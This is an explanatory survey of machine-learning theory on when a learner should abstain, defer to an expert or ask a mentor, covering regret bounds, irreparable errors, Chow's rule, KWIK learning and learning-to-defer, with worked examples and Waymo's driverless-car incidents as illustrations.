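# Learning with Abstention and Deferral: When a Model Should Decline to Act, Ask a Mentor or Hand Over to a Human

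## What it means for a learner to decline, defer or ask

Learning with abstention and deferral is the part of machine learning concerned with systems that need not act on every case. An ordinary learner (a program that improves from data or experience) returns an answer or action for every input, however unfamiliar. A learner that can abstain or defer may instead take a harmless default action, pass the case to someone else, or ask an expert what to do. Researchers study when a learner should use these options and how much performance it loses by doing so. These questions matter most where a wrong action does lasting damage, as in driving or surgery.

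### Four responses to an unfamiliar situation

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly one-third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis, and put out traffic lights on major roads. The cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it may also request a confirmation check before the car moves. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests, which had caused no trouble in smaller outages, piled up. The delays worsened congestion, and Waymo then paused the service and directed the fleet to pull over and park.

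A self-driving car at an unlit traffic light can guess, driving on as its existing rules suggest. It can also park, or hand the decision to a person. Or it can ask a person what to do and remember the answer for the next unlit light.

A learner *commits* when it acts on its existing policy, the rule that assigns an action to each situation, as a driverless car does when it drives on. When the situation is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike those the learner trained on or has already met, committing is close to guessing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after its cars carried on where they should have held back. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three cars entered an active construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles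 forming a blockade. Waymo said these incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

To *abstain* is to decline to act on the case and take a *safe default* instead. Theorists assume this default action does no harm and usually give it a score of zero. Abstaining takes up nobody else's time, but the learner learns nothing from it. In the model in *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026), a learner that abstains never finds out what would have happened if it had acted on the case.

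To *defer* is to hand the case to a person or another system to decide. The learner may learn nothing from this, even if the case turns out well. To *ask a mentor* is to query an expert, who shows what they would do in the current situation, so that the learner can reuse the answer in similar ones. If this works, the learner asks less often over time.

Real systems and formal models do not always keep handovers and queries separate. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the learner delegates a move to an advisor and watches the advisor make it. This is a handover in form, but it works as a query because the learner draws conclusions from what the advisor did. Waymo's confirmation checks are somewhere between the two. The company did learn from the blackout, but through its engineers, who wrote a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional outages.

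A default action such as stopping is not safe in every situation. A self-driving taxi stopped at the kerb is close to harmless, but one that stops in a traffic lane during an emergency may block an ambulance. Stopping is also unsafe for a surgical robot halfway through an incision, which may have no safe default.

### Rewards and regret

Theorists reduce such cases to a common format. In each round, the learner observes a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The horizon, written T, is the number of rounds over which the theorist judges the learner. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) starts with the simplest version, the multi-armed bandit. It is named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payoffs. The gambler sees only the payoff of the machine just played, and so must use some rounds for exploration,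 which means playing machines other than the one that looks best so far in order to gain information.

Theorists measure how well a learner does by its *regret*, the reward it lost compared with a reference, often the best choice in hindsight. Total reward is a poor measure because some problems offer more reward than others. The table below shows how to calculate regret over five rounds of a problem like Liaw and Plaut's, in which the learner either commits and gets a reward it cannot see beforehand, or abstains and gets zero.

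| Round | Reward for committing | Learner's choice | Learner's reward | Best available reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | commit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | abstain | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 | commit | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.9 | abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | commit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Needless caution in round 2 adds 0.5 to the regret, and a bad gamble in round 3 adds 0.4. Regret suits the study of abstention because it measures both mistakes on one scale. A learner that always abstains is safe, but its regret in this example would be 1.9.

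When a mentor is available, the learner's performance can be measured against the mentor's. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) start the learner and the mentor from the same state and let each follow its own trajectory. If the learner wrecks its car in the third round, it is compared in every remaining round with a mentor whose car still drives.

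### Why a single mistake usually counts for little

The usual goal is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than the horizon T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero as T grows. A simple method from *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* can achieve this. If there are two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, the learner tries each one N times and then repeats whichever did better on average.

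The trial phase adds at most N to the regret, because only the rounds spent on the worse action lose anything, and each loses at most 1. A longer trial makes the later choice more reliable, and the expected loss in each remaining round is at most of the order of √(log T / N). Total regret is roughly smallest when the losses from the two phases are equal, which happens at N ≈ T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Regret is then also of the order of T^(2/3). Ignoring constants as well, that is 100 over a thousand rounds and 10,000 over a million, so the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

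The argument depends on the loss in any round being at most 1. The learner can then risk trying everything, since one mistake adds at most 1/T to the average. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that this goal assumes the absence of catastrophe. A small calculation supports their objection. Suppose regret measures the added chance of disaster and totals √T, which is sublinear. Over 10,000 rounds the total is 100 and the average is only 0.01. But a learner that runs a 1% risk of disaster in every round has a 0.99^10,000 chance of getting through all 10,000, which is less than one in 10^43.

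They therefore demand *subconstant* regret, which means that the total regret over a run goes to zero as the run's length, T, grows. The comparison is between runs of different lengths, since total loss cannot shrink during a single run. A learner that will run for a million rounds must start with stricter settings than one that will run for a thousand, so that its risk over the whole run is smaller.

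### Irreparable errors

An *irreparable error* is a mistake that later good performance cannot make up for. Some papers call it a catastrophe. Theorists model it in two main ways.

One way is to remove the lower limit on rewards. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the reward for a commitment is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, on the grounds that a single action can do unlimited harm but seldom does unlimited good. If the reward in round 3 of the table were −4,000 instead of −0.4, regret would rise from 0.9 to 4,000.5. Over a long enough horizon, that loss would add little to the average regret per round, but no horizon fixed in advance is long enough for every possible loss.

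The other way is the *trap state*, a state with poor reward that the learner cannot leave. It requires a model in which actions change the learner's situation. The standard one is the Markov decision process, where the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. Kosoy's example has two states. In the starting state, action a earns 1 every round, while action b moves the learner to a second state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. The learner loses at most 1 in any single round, but one wrong move early on loses it nearly T in total, so bounded rewards do not prevent large losses when actions have lasting effects. Sublinear regret is also much harder to achieve here than in the slot-machine problem, because the learner's chance of falling into such a trap must go to zero.

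Much everyday damage by software agents seems better described as a trap. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleted records, sent messages and completed payments, and points out that an early irreversible step limits which corrections are possible later. The harm in such cases is the whole course of events that follows the step.

Liaw and Plaut also describe a separate tradition that leaves the reward unchanged and imposes safety as a constraint, such as a cap on how much damage the learner may do while maximising reward. The difficulty described in the next section also arises in this approach.

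### The Heaven or Hell problem

A learner may have no way to find out which actions are irreparable except by trying them. The standard illustration is the *Heaven or Hell* problem, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits to work by Hutter from 2005. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) gives it three states and two actions. From the starting state, one action leads to heaven, where the learner receives a reward of 1 in every round, and the other leads to hell, where it receives nothing. The learner cannot leave either state once it gets there. It may know all of this except which action leads where.

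The learner cannot tell the two possible worlds apart before its first move. Suppose it picks action 1 with probability p. Its expected regret is pT if action 2 is right and (1 − p)T if action 1 is right. These add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in one of the two worlds. A better algorithm cannot avoid this loss, and a longer horizon does not help because the loss grows in proportion to T.

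A safe default solves only part of the problem. If a third action keeps the learner in the starting state at a reward of zero, the learner can avoid hell indefinitely, but it forgoes heaven in every round, so its regret is T. The learner has no evidence about whether an untried action leads to heaven or hell, so it risks a large loss whether it tries the action or avoids it.

Standard exploration methods handle the dilemma by trying actions without regard to the danger. Kosoy observes that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a more general result that, to learn the best policy in the long run in an unrestricted environment, an agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including irreversible ones. The paper concludes that an agent in such an environment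 cannot guarantee safety on its own.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

Any useful guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption, and the choice of assumption largely determines what a theorem is worth in practice.

Most of the literature assumes that all errors are recoverable. Some authors reset the environment at regular intervals, so a crash ruins only one episode. Others require that every state be reachable from every other. Still others make the assumption less visibly, by comparing the learner with the reference only on the states the learner has actually reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that a learner in an irrecoverably bad state then counts as a success, because no available action would do better there. These assumptions are reasonable for a board game or an accurate simulator, but Kosoy considers them unacceptable for spacecraft or surgery when the simulator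 does not capture the physical world well enough.

Prior knowledge of what is safe removes the problem. If the learner has a complete list of forbidden actions, it can explore the rest freely. Somebody has this knowledge for tasks that people already perform, but Kosoy notes that much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally.

A safe default, meaning one action known to be harmless, is a weaker requirement, but the three-action version of Heaven or Hell shows that it is not enough alone. Liaw and Plaut also assume that the existing policy does well on familiar inputs, which gives their mentor-free algorithm a starting point.

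A learner can resolve the Heaven or Hell problem by asking a mentor once. Ebtekar and Cohen stress that their mentor only has to know a safe action and need not recognise every dangerous one. But Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor as the number of such systems grows. The San Francisco blackout suggests that many learners may also need help at the same moment, since an event that is unfamiliar to one car tends to be unfamiliar to the whole fleet. The theorems on mentors limit how many queries one learner makes over its whole run, but not how many learners ask at once.

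### Similar situations, similar outcomes

With a mentor or a trusted policy the learner still needs a way to carry knowledge from one situation to the next, because outside toy problems it rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. The usual tool is the *Lipschitz assumption*: similar situations have similar outcomes. Write x and x′ for two situations, each a list of numbers that describes its features, and r(x) for the reward of committing in x. The assumption is that

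|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a fixed number, the largest rate at which the reward can change with distance.

Suppose L is 2 and committing in a known situation earns 0.6. At a distance of 0.1 from that situation, the reward must lie between 0.4 and 0.8, so committing is safe. At a distance of 0.5, it could be as low as −0.4. The lowest possible reward reaches zero at a distance of 0.6/2 = 0.3, and beyond that the learner has reason to abstain or ask. The assumption therefore lets a program measure how unfamiliar a situation is as a distance.

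Plaut and colleagues use a variant they call local generalization. They assume that an action the mentor recommends in one situation does almost as well in a similar situation as the action the mentor would choose there. The difference is again at most L times the distance between the two situations. Their learner needs to know only how far the present situation is from those it has already asked about, not the value of L.

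Whether the assumption holds then depends on how one measures distance. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which normally carry a similar cancer risk. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only size would break the assumption, and they reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. That is correct, but finding such an encoding is the hard part, and it is left to whoever builds the system's encoding. The blockade on the California freeway shows the difficulty. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, by Hogan, describes the manoeuvre, in which a police car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. An encoding that recorded only positions and speeds might place this close to a slow car with free road beside it, where overtaking is right, even though overtaking the police car is dangerous.

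Adding features to the description helps to separate such cases, but it also greatly increases the number of examples the learner needs. If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the learner needs one known example for every combination of intervals of width 0.1, it needs 10 examples with one feature and ten billion with ten.

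## Proofs about abstaining when every mistake can be afforded

The oldest results on abstention concern mistakes that incur a known loss and don't affect the next case, as when a sorting machine misreads a postcode. The learner then only has to compare the expected loss from answering with the loss from declining.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the learner's best answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, or

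p ≥ 1 − c

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit this model to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, after whom the threshold is named. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) derives the rule in a short proof that minimises the loss on each case separately, which works because the decision on one case does not change the loss on any other. The same comparison of 1 − p with c appears in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) for problems with many possible labels. With two labels, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so a learner has no reason to abstain if c is above 1/2.

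A more general version gives a right answer a gain g, a wrong answer a loss l and abstention a value of zero. Answering is worth pg − (1 − p)l on average, and this is at least zero when

p ≥ l / (g + l)

With a gain of 1, a loss of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, a loss of 9 puts it at 0.9 and a loss of 99 puts it at 0.99.

### Coverage and selective risk

With a higher threshold, the learner answers fewer cases and makes fewer errors on them. *Coverage* is the share of cases the learner answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate on those cases. The table below covers 1,000 cases in five groups of 200. The learner's best answer is right with probability 0.995 in the safest group and 0.95, 0.92, 0.75 and 0.55 in the next four. Each row adds the next group to the cases the learner answers. The last three columns show the total score if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, 9 or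 99.

| Lowest p accepted | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Score, loss of 1 | Score, loss of 9 | Score, loss of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 20% | 1 | 0.5% | 198 | 190 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 11 | 2.8% | 378 | 290 | −700 |
| 0.92 | 60% | 27 | 4.5% | 546 | 330 | −2,100 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 77 | 9.6% | 646 | 30 | −6,900 |
| 0.55 | 100% | 167 | 16.7% | 666 | −670 | −15,700 |

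The score is best at full coverage when the loss is 1, at 60% coverage when the loss is 9, and at 20% coverage when the loss is 99, as expected from the respective thresholds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99.

Designers often find it hard to say how bad abstaining is relative to a mistake. A hospital, for example, may have no common unit for a missed tumour and an hour of a radiologist's time. Franc and colleagues therefore also consider a designer who caps the selective risk and maximises coverage, and one who sets a minimum coverage and minimises the selective risk. They prove that the same kind of strategy is optimal in every version of the problem. It answers when the expected loss is below a threshold, abstains when the loss is above it, and if necessary tosses a weighted coin when the two are equal.

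A cap on selective risk is weaker protection than it may appear, because it applies to the average and so lets a learner that answers very safe cases answer some risky ones too. With a cap of 5%, the learner in the table can answer the three safest groups and another 15 cases from the fourth, even though each of those 15 has a 25% chance of being wrong.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if p is the true chance of being right. Suppose a right answer gains 1, a wrong answer loses 9 and abstaining scores 0. If a model reports p = 0.95 for cases it gets right 80% of the time, the rule tells it to answer, because the expected gain calculated from p is 0.5 per case. The model actually loses an average of 1.0 per case, which is worse than abstaining.

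The usual remedy is calibration, which means adjusting the reported probabilities to match observed frequencies. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) does this for language-model agents that turn clinical questions into database queries. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses a set number of points, and abstaining never loses points. The system calibrates its estimate of p before it applies Chow's rule.

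Calibration removes only part of the loss. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) separates the loss from miscalibration from a *grouping* loss, which arises when a model gives the same probability to cases that differ. For example, a model might give a 0.9 chance of being right on each of 100 cases, when the true chance is 0.99 for half of them and 0.81 for the other half. The model is perfectly calibrated, since the average is 0.9. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, answering all 100 earns nothing on average, while a learner that could tell the halves apart would answer only the safer half and earn 45. Recalibration can't recover those 45 points, because it would still give all 100 cases the same probability.

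In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) reach a similar conclusion by comparing real classifiers with an ideal one whose confidence scores rank every right answer above every wrong one. With such scores, a classifier that is 83.3% accurate overall, like the one in the table, could answer 80% of cases without error. They attribute the gap between real classifiers and this ideal to randomness in the cases themselves, models that are too simple, scores that rank cases in the wrong order, small samples, and other causes, including imperfect training and changes in the data. Calibration methods that only rescale the scores have little effect on the ranking, while methods that use more of the model's internal features, or several models, improve it more.

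Changes in the data matter most for safety. Calibrating a model on past cases does not guarantee that it will be calibrated on unfamiliar ones, so Chow's rule is least dependable on out-of-distribution inputs, where the learner most needs it.

### Learning with no wrong answers allowed

A learner that starts without reliable probabilities must learn from the cases it meets, and whether it answers or abstains may affect what it finds out. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) set a strict standard for such a learner in *Knows What It Knows*, usually shortened to KWIK.

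The learner starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which is true. In each round, an adversary chooses an input and can pick the hardest one. The learner must either answer within ε of the truth or say "I don't know", after which it observes the outcome, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run. The learner must fail with probability at most δ and keep the number of "I don't know" replies below a fixed limit, however long the run lasts. These replies are closer to queries than to plain abstention, because the learner always gets information in return.

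If the set of rules is finite and there is no noise, a simple method meets the standard. The learner keeps every rule that fits the outcomes so far. When all the remaining rules give the same answer for a case, the learner gives that answer. When they differ, it replies "I don't know", observes the correct answer and removes every rule that was wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, so the number of these replies is at most the number of rules minus one.

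Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar owner who wants to predict fights from the guest list. One patron starts a fight on every visit unless another patron, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner doesn't know who either of them is. With ten patrons there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times. An owner who memorised the outcome for every possible set of guests could have to say it 1,024 times.

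A learner needs more replies when the replies are noisy. To learn a coin's probability of heads, it needs (1/2ε²) · ln(2/δ) replies, which is about 1,060 for a tolerance ε of 0.05 and a failure probability δ of 1%. Some problems also become far harder when errors are forbidden. Consider a rule that gives "yes" only if certain features out of n are all present. A learner that may err can guess "no" whenever it is unsure and will make at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) replies. With 40 features, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may need about a million replies.

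The accuracy guarantee also requires the true rule to be among the candidates. If it is not, the remaining rules can all agree on a wrong answer.

### When abstaining hides the outcome

*Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) allows errors, and assigns a loss of at most 1 to an error and c to an abstention. In each round the learner chooses among N "experts", which here are fixed prediction rules rather than mentors. Each rule has its own region of inputs on which it abstains. The learner sees the true label only if the rule it follows makes a prediction, and it can then work out how every other rule would have done. If the rule abstains, the learner finds out nothing about how well the rules that would have predicted would have done.

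This gap in the evidence can mislead a learner permanently. Cortes and colleagues describe two rules, red and blue, for inputs between 0 and 1. Red predicts on the lower half of the range and abstains on the upper half, while blue predicts on both. Suppose red errs 20% of the time on the lower half and blue 30%, blue never errs on the upper half, and c is 0.2. If both halves are equally common, red's average loss per round is 0.2 and blue's is 0.15.

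Suppose the early inputs fall in the lower half. The learner estimates red's loss at 0.2 and blue's at 0.3, and therefore chooses red. On upper-half inputs it then follows red and abstains, so it never observes that blue would have been right. Lower-half inputs keep reinforcing the wrong estimate of 0.3 for blue. The learner loses 0.05 per round indefinitely, or 500 over 10,000 rounds, so its regret is linear.

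Cortes and colleagues offer two algorithms as remedies. One, for inputs chosen by an adversary, picks rules at random and divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, so that rarely seen losses count for more. This corrects the bias and keeps regret to at most √(2(c² + 1) · T · log N). The other, UCB-GT, is for inputs drawn at random from a fixed source. It uses one rule's rounds to update another only if the first rule seldom abstains where the second predicts. When the label is hidden, it provisionally assumes that the predicting rule was right, which keeps that rule in contention. Its regret grows only with log T. In tests on ten datasets, with 2,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, UCB-GT beat a standard bandit algorithm at every abstention penalty they report, and on most datasets it came close to a learner that always saw the label.

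### When abstaining lowers regret

The option to abstain can greatly reduce regret if the learner sees the outcome even when it abstains. In *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020) study a learner that receives predictions of 0 or 1 from N experts, then predicts or abstains, and always sees the true outcome afterwards. An error adds 1 to the learner's loss, and abstaining adds c, which must be less than 1/2.

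The algorithm gives each expert a weight that shrinks with every error. Let q be the share of the total weight behind the more popular answer. The learner abstains with probability 2(1 − q) and otherwise gives that answer. It always abstains when the weight is evenly split, abstains a fifth of the time when the split is 90 to 10, and never abstains when the experts are unanimous.

To see why this helps, let r be the share of the weight on experts who turn out to be wrong. A learner that followed one expert at random, in proportion to weight, would have an expected loss of r. The abstaining learner's expected loss is

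r − (1 − 2c) · min(r, 1 − r)

Abstaining reduces loss most when the experts are evenly divided. Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that this reduction offsets all but a fixed amount of the loss incurred while learning which expert is best. Regret is at most log N / (2(1 − 2c)), however long the run. Without abstention, the best possible bound is of the order of √(T log N).

With 100 experts and a million rounds, their bound without abstention is about 1,500. An abstention cost of 0.4 reduces it to 11.5, and even a cost of 0.49, just below the expected loss of 0.5 from tossing a coin, reduces it to 115. These bounds hold on average over the learner's random choices. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) adds bounds that hold with high probability.

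Part of the improvement arises because Neu and Zhivotovskiy compare the learner, which can abstain, with the best single expert, which cannot. In the setting of Cortes and colleagues, the experts can abstain too, and the learner does not see the label when it abstains. Neu and Zhivotovskiy leave open whether comparably fast rates are possible there.

Yang, Jin and Tan (2024), in *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention*, apply the idea to the slot-machine problem. In each round the learner chooses one of K machines, or arms, and decides whether to accept its payoff, which it sees either way. One of their examples is a clinical trial that buys insurance against a treatment's bad effects and still observes them, though they stress that this is a stylised illustration, not a proposal for real trials.

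In the *fixed-regret* version, declining the payoff adds c to the regret. Each inferior arm has an average payoff that is Δ below the best arm's. Over a long run, each one contributes about 2 · min(Δ, c)/Δ² · log T to the regret, compared with 2/Δ · log T when the learner cannot abstain. For six inferior arms, each with Δ = 0.3, and c = 0.1, the total falls from 40 log T to 13.3 log T. The learner must still try the inferior arms just as often, but each trial adds less regret.

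In the worst case, if c is below √(K/T), the learner does best to abstain in every round, for a total regret of cT. If c is above that threshold, its regret is of order √(KT), the same order as without abstention. With seven arms and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is about 0.026.

In the *fixed-reward* version, abstaining earns a set reward c instead. If c is at least as high as the best arm's average, abstaining is the right choice and there is nothing to explore. If c lies between the best arm's average and the others, abstaining again reduces the regret from exploration. The worst-case regret stays at √(KT) for any c. Yang and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for both versions, so no algorithm can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor.

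Liaw and Plaut's learner, by contrast, gets no feedback when it abstains. Yang and colleagues note that the bandit version of the option would be useless under that assumption, because the learner would skip a round and incur a penalty without learning anything. The benefits in this part of the literature therefore depend on being able to observe the result of a risky action without suffering it. A simulator or a cautious trial may make this possible, but stopping a car at a junction doesn't show what would have happened if it had kept going.

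### Inputs that an adversary inserts

KWIK learning assumes that an adversary controls every input, which is often too pessimistic. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes a stream of ordinary inputs, drawn at random from one source, into which an adversary may insert any number of others. The learner does not know which inputs were inserted. Its error score counts every wrong answer and every abstention on an ordinary input, but not abstentions on inserted inputs.

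The simplest example is a rule that gives "yes" above some unknown cut-off between 0 and 1. With random inputs, the learner soon narrows down the cut-off and seldom errs. But an adversary that keeps choosing points from the interval where the cut-off could still lie can force an unlimited number of errors on a learner that has to answer. A learner that may abstain can do so on these points, but if it abstains too readily, it will also abstain on ordinary cases.

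Goel and colleagues resolve this by measuring how much uncertainty remains about the rule. The learner answers where it would learn a lot from a mistake, and abstains in other regions of high uncertainty. Their bounds use the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for cut-offs. If the learner knows the distribution of the ordinary inputs, the bound on its error is of the order of d² log T. If it does not, the bound is of the order of √(T log T) for rules of VC dimension 1, and they prove a similar one for rules shaped like boxes. For d = 1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the two bounds are about 14 and 3,700, so the guarantee is much stronger when the learner knows the distribution.

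Neither bound depends on the number of inserted inputs. However, both assume that every label, including those on inserted inputs, is correct and follows one of the candidate rules, so they don't cover an adversary that can also corrupt labels.

### Choosing treatments from past records

Doctors and public agencies often have to choose a policy from old records, without a chance to experiment. Each record shows what happened to a person under the treatment they received, but not what would have happened otherwise. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025, presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026) lets the policy assign treatment, assign no treatment or abstain. Abstaining is scored as the average of the two outcomes, as if a coin toss had decided the treatment, plus a small bonus b.

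Their algorithm splits the records into two halves. It uses the first half to find the policy that appears best, along with all those that are nearly as good. It changes each of these policies to abstain wherever it disagrees with the one that appeared best, then uses the second half to pick the best of the modified policies. The algorithm treats disagreement among good policies as a sign of doubt, and never has to estimate the treatment's effect on each person.

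With m records, the shortfall against the best policy that never abstains is of order 1/m, ignoring logarithms, compared with 1/√m without the bonus. For 10,000 records, that is 0.0001 against 0.01, but the fast bound also contains a factor of 1/b, so a tiny bonus cancels much of the advantage. The proof assumes that no hidden factor influenced both treatment and outcome, that every kind of person had some minimum chance of each option, and that the class of policies has a finite VC dimension. The bonus is also a strong assumption, because if both options are harmful, an abstention worth slightly more than their average is harmful too.

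A more practical variant replaces each abstention with whatever the existing policy would do, and adopts the new policy only if a test on fresh records supports an improvement. In simulations, Sawarni and colleagues kept the rate of false approvals at or below 5%. A simpler method that never abstains did better with 500 records or fewer. With 1,000 or more, their method found improvements more often, and the improvements were larger.

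### What one error may cost

These guarantees are for settings where the damage from a single mistake is limited. Cortes and colleagues, like Neu and Zhivotovskiy, set the loss from an error at no more than 1, Goel and colleagues count every error equally, and Sawarni and colleagues keep all outcomes between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues allow single payoffs of any size, but each arm has a finite average. Their worst-case bound includes the sum of the gaps between the best arm and the others, a term researchers usually neglect even though an arm whose gap is 4,000 adds 4,000 to it.

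If an error incurs a loss of L instead of 1, and the loss from abstaining is small by comparison, Neu and Zhivotovskiy's bound becomes roughly L · (log N)/2. For 100 experts, that equals the loss from 2.3 errors, however long the run. This is acceptable when an error means a misread postcode, but it offers no protection when a single error can wreck a car.

KWIK learning comes closest to an exception. Cortes and colleagues relate it to a version of their own problem in which an error carries an infinite penalty and the label is always visible. Without noise, Li and colleagues' method for finite sets of rules never errs, because the learner starts with a list that contains the true rule and can reply "I don't know" at no risk and then see the answer. With noise, a run can still fail with probability δ, and the framework does not quantify the loss from a failure.

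Chow's formula works for any finite loss, but as the loss grows, the evidence needed to apply it soon becomes impossible to collect. If a correct answer gains 1 and a mistake loses a million, answering is worthwhile only with a 99.9999% chance of being right. Confirming that level at 95% confidence would take about three million answers without an error, all on cases like the one at hand. If the loss has no known limit, as in Liaw and Plaut's model, the formula gives no threshold below certainty.

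## Proofs about handing cases to an available expert

A learner that abstains can treat the loss from declining as a fixed number, but the loss from deferring depends on how well whoever takes over handles the case. *Learning to defer* is the study of systems that learn both a predictor and a deferral rule from data. The deferral rule decides whether the predictor or an expert answers each case. An expert here is a person or another model whose decision is final but may be wrong.

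### The optimal deferral rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the standard formulation. Write x for the description of a case, y for its correct answer, h(x) for the predictor's answer and m for the expert's. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not, and let c(x) be the fee for asking, measured in errors. The system's loss is

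L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + (1{m ≠ y} + c(x)) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where E is the average over cases and 1{·} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

As with Chow's rule, each case has its own best choice. Let p_model be the chance that the most likely answer is right, and p_expert the chance that the expert is right on cases with this description. Answering loses 1 − p_model on average and deferring loses 1 − p_expert + c. The system should therefore defer when

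p_expert − c ≥ p_model

The expert may know things that x leaves out. For example, a radiologist may also have examined the patient. Even then, the rule requires only the expert's success rate on cases with the same x.

In the example below, the expert is worse than the model on average but better on one group of cases.

| Group | Cases | Model right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 95% | 85% |
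| B | 200 | 85% | 98% |
| C | 200 | 60% | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 86% | 80.6% |

The model alone gets 860 cases right. Deferring where the model is least confident sends group C to the expert and lowers this to 840. The optimal rule defers group B and gets 886 right. A fee of 0.05 would not change this choice, because the expert's advantage in group B is 0.13, but a fee of 0.15 would make every deferral a loss.

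The rule needs two probabilities, one more than Chow's rule, and the system must estimate both from past cases. Either estimate may be wrong on an out-of-distribution case.

### Why training needs a substitute loss

A neural network learns by making small adjustments to its parameters, each in a direction that reduces the loss. A count of errors can't provide that direction, because a small adjustment usually changes none of the network's answers.

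The difficulty remains even for simple models. A linear rule compares a weighted sum of a case's features with a threshold. Without deferral, if some linear rule classifies every case correctly, a standard algorithm finds one quickly. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this fails with deferral. Even if a linear predictor and a linear deferral rule exist that together make no errors, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate even slightly below one half, unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The proof uses an expert who always answers "no". The system then outputs "yes" only if it keeps the case and its predictor outputs "yes", so it has to learn two linear conditions at once, a problem already known to be hard.

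Researchers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that replaces the error count. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the true loss.

Mozannar and Sontag build one by treating "defer" as an extra answer. For a problem with K possible answers, the model produces K + 1 scores and converts them into positive shares that add up to 1. Write q_y for the share on the correct answer and q_defer for the share on "defer". The training loss on a past case, with no fee, is

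−log q_y − 1{m = y} · log q_defer

The first term falls as the correct answer gains weight. The second applies only if the expert was right, and falls as "defer" gains weight. Averaged over cases with the same description, the logarithm for each answer counts in proportion to that answer's probability, and the logarithm for "defer" in proportion to p_expert. A sum of this kind is smallest when the shares are proportional to those weights, which add up to 1 + p_expert. The best shares are therefore

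q_y = P(y | x) / (1 + p_expert) and q_defer = p_expert / (1 + p_expert)

"Defer" has the largest share when p_expert exceeds the probability of the most likely answer, which is also when the optimal rule defers. If the cases in the table have two possible answers, the answers in group B have shares of 0.43 and 0.08 and "defer" has 0.49, so the system defers. In group C, the answers have shares of 0.40 and 0.27 and "defer" has 0.33, so the system answers.

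The method needs only one extra output on an existing network, plus records of the expert's past decisions. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, with a simulated expert who knew five of them. Trained on 2,000 images, their system was 70.1% accurate. A system that trained separate models of the task and the expert, then compared their confidence, reached 62.3%.

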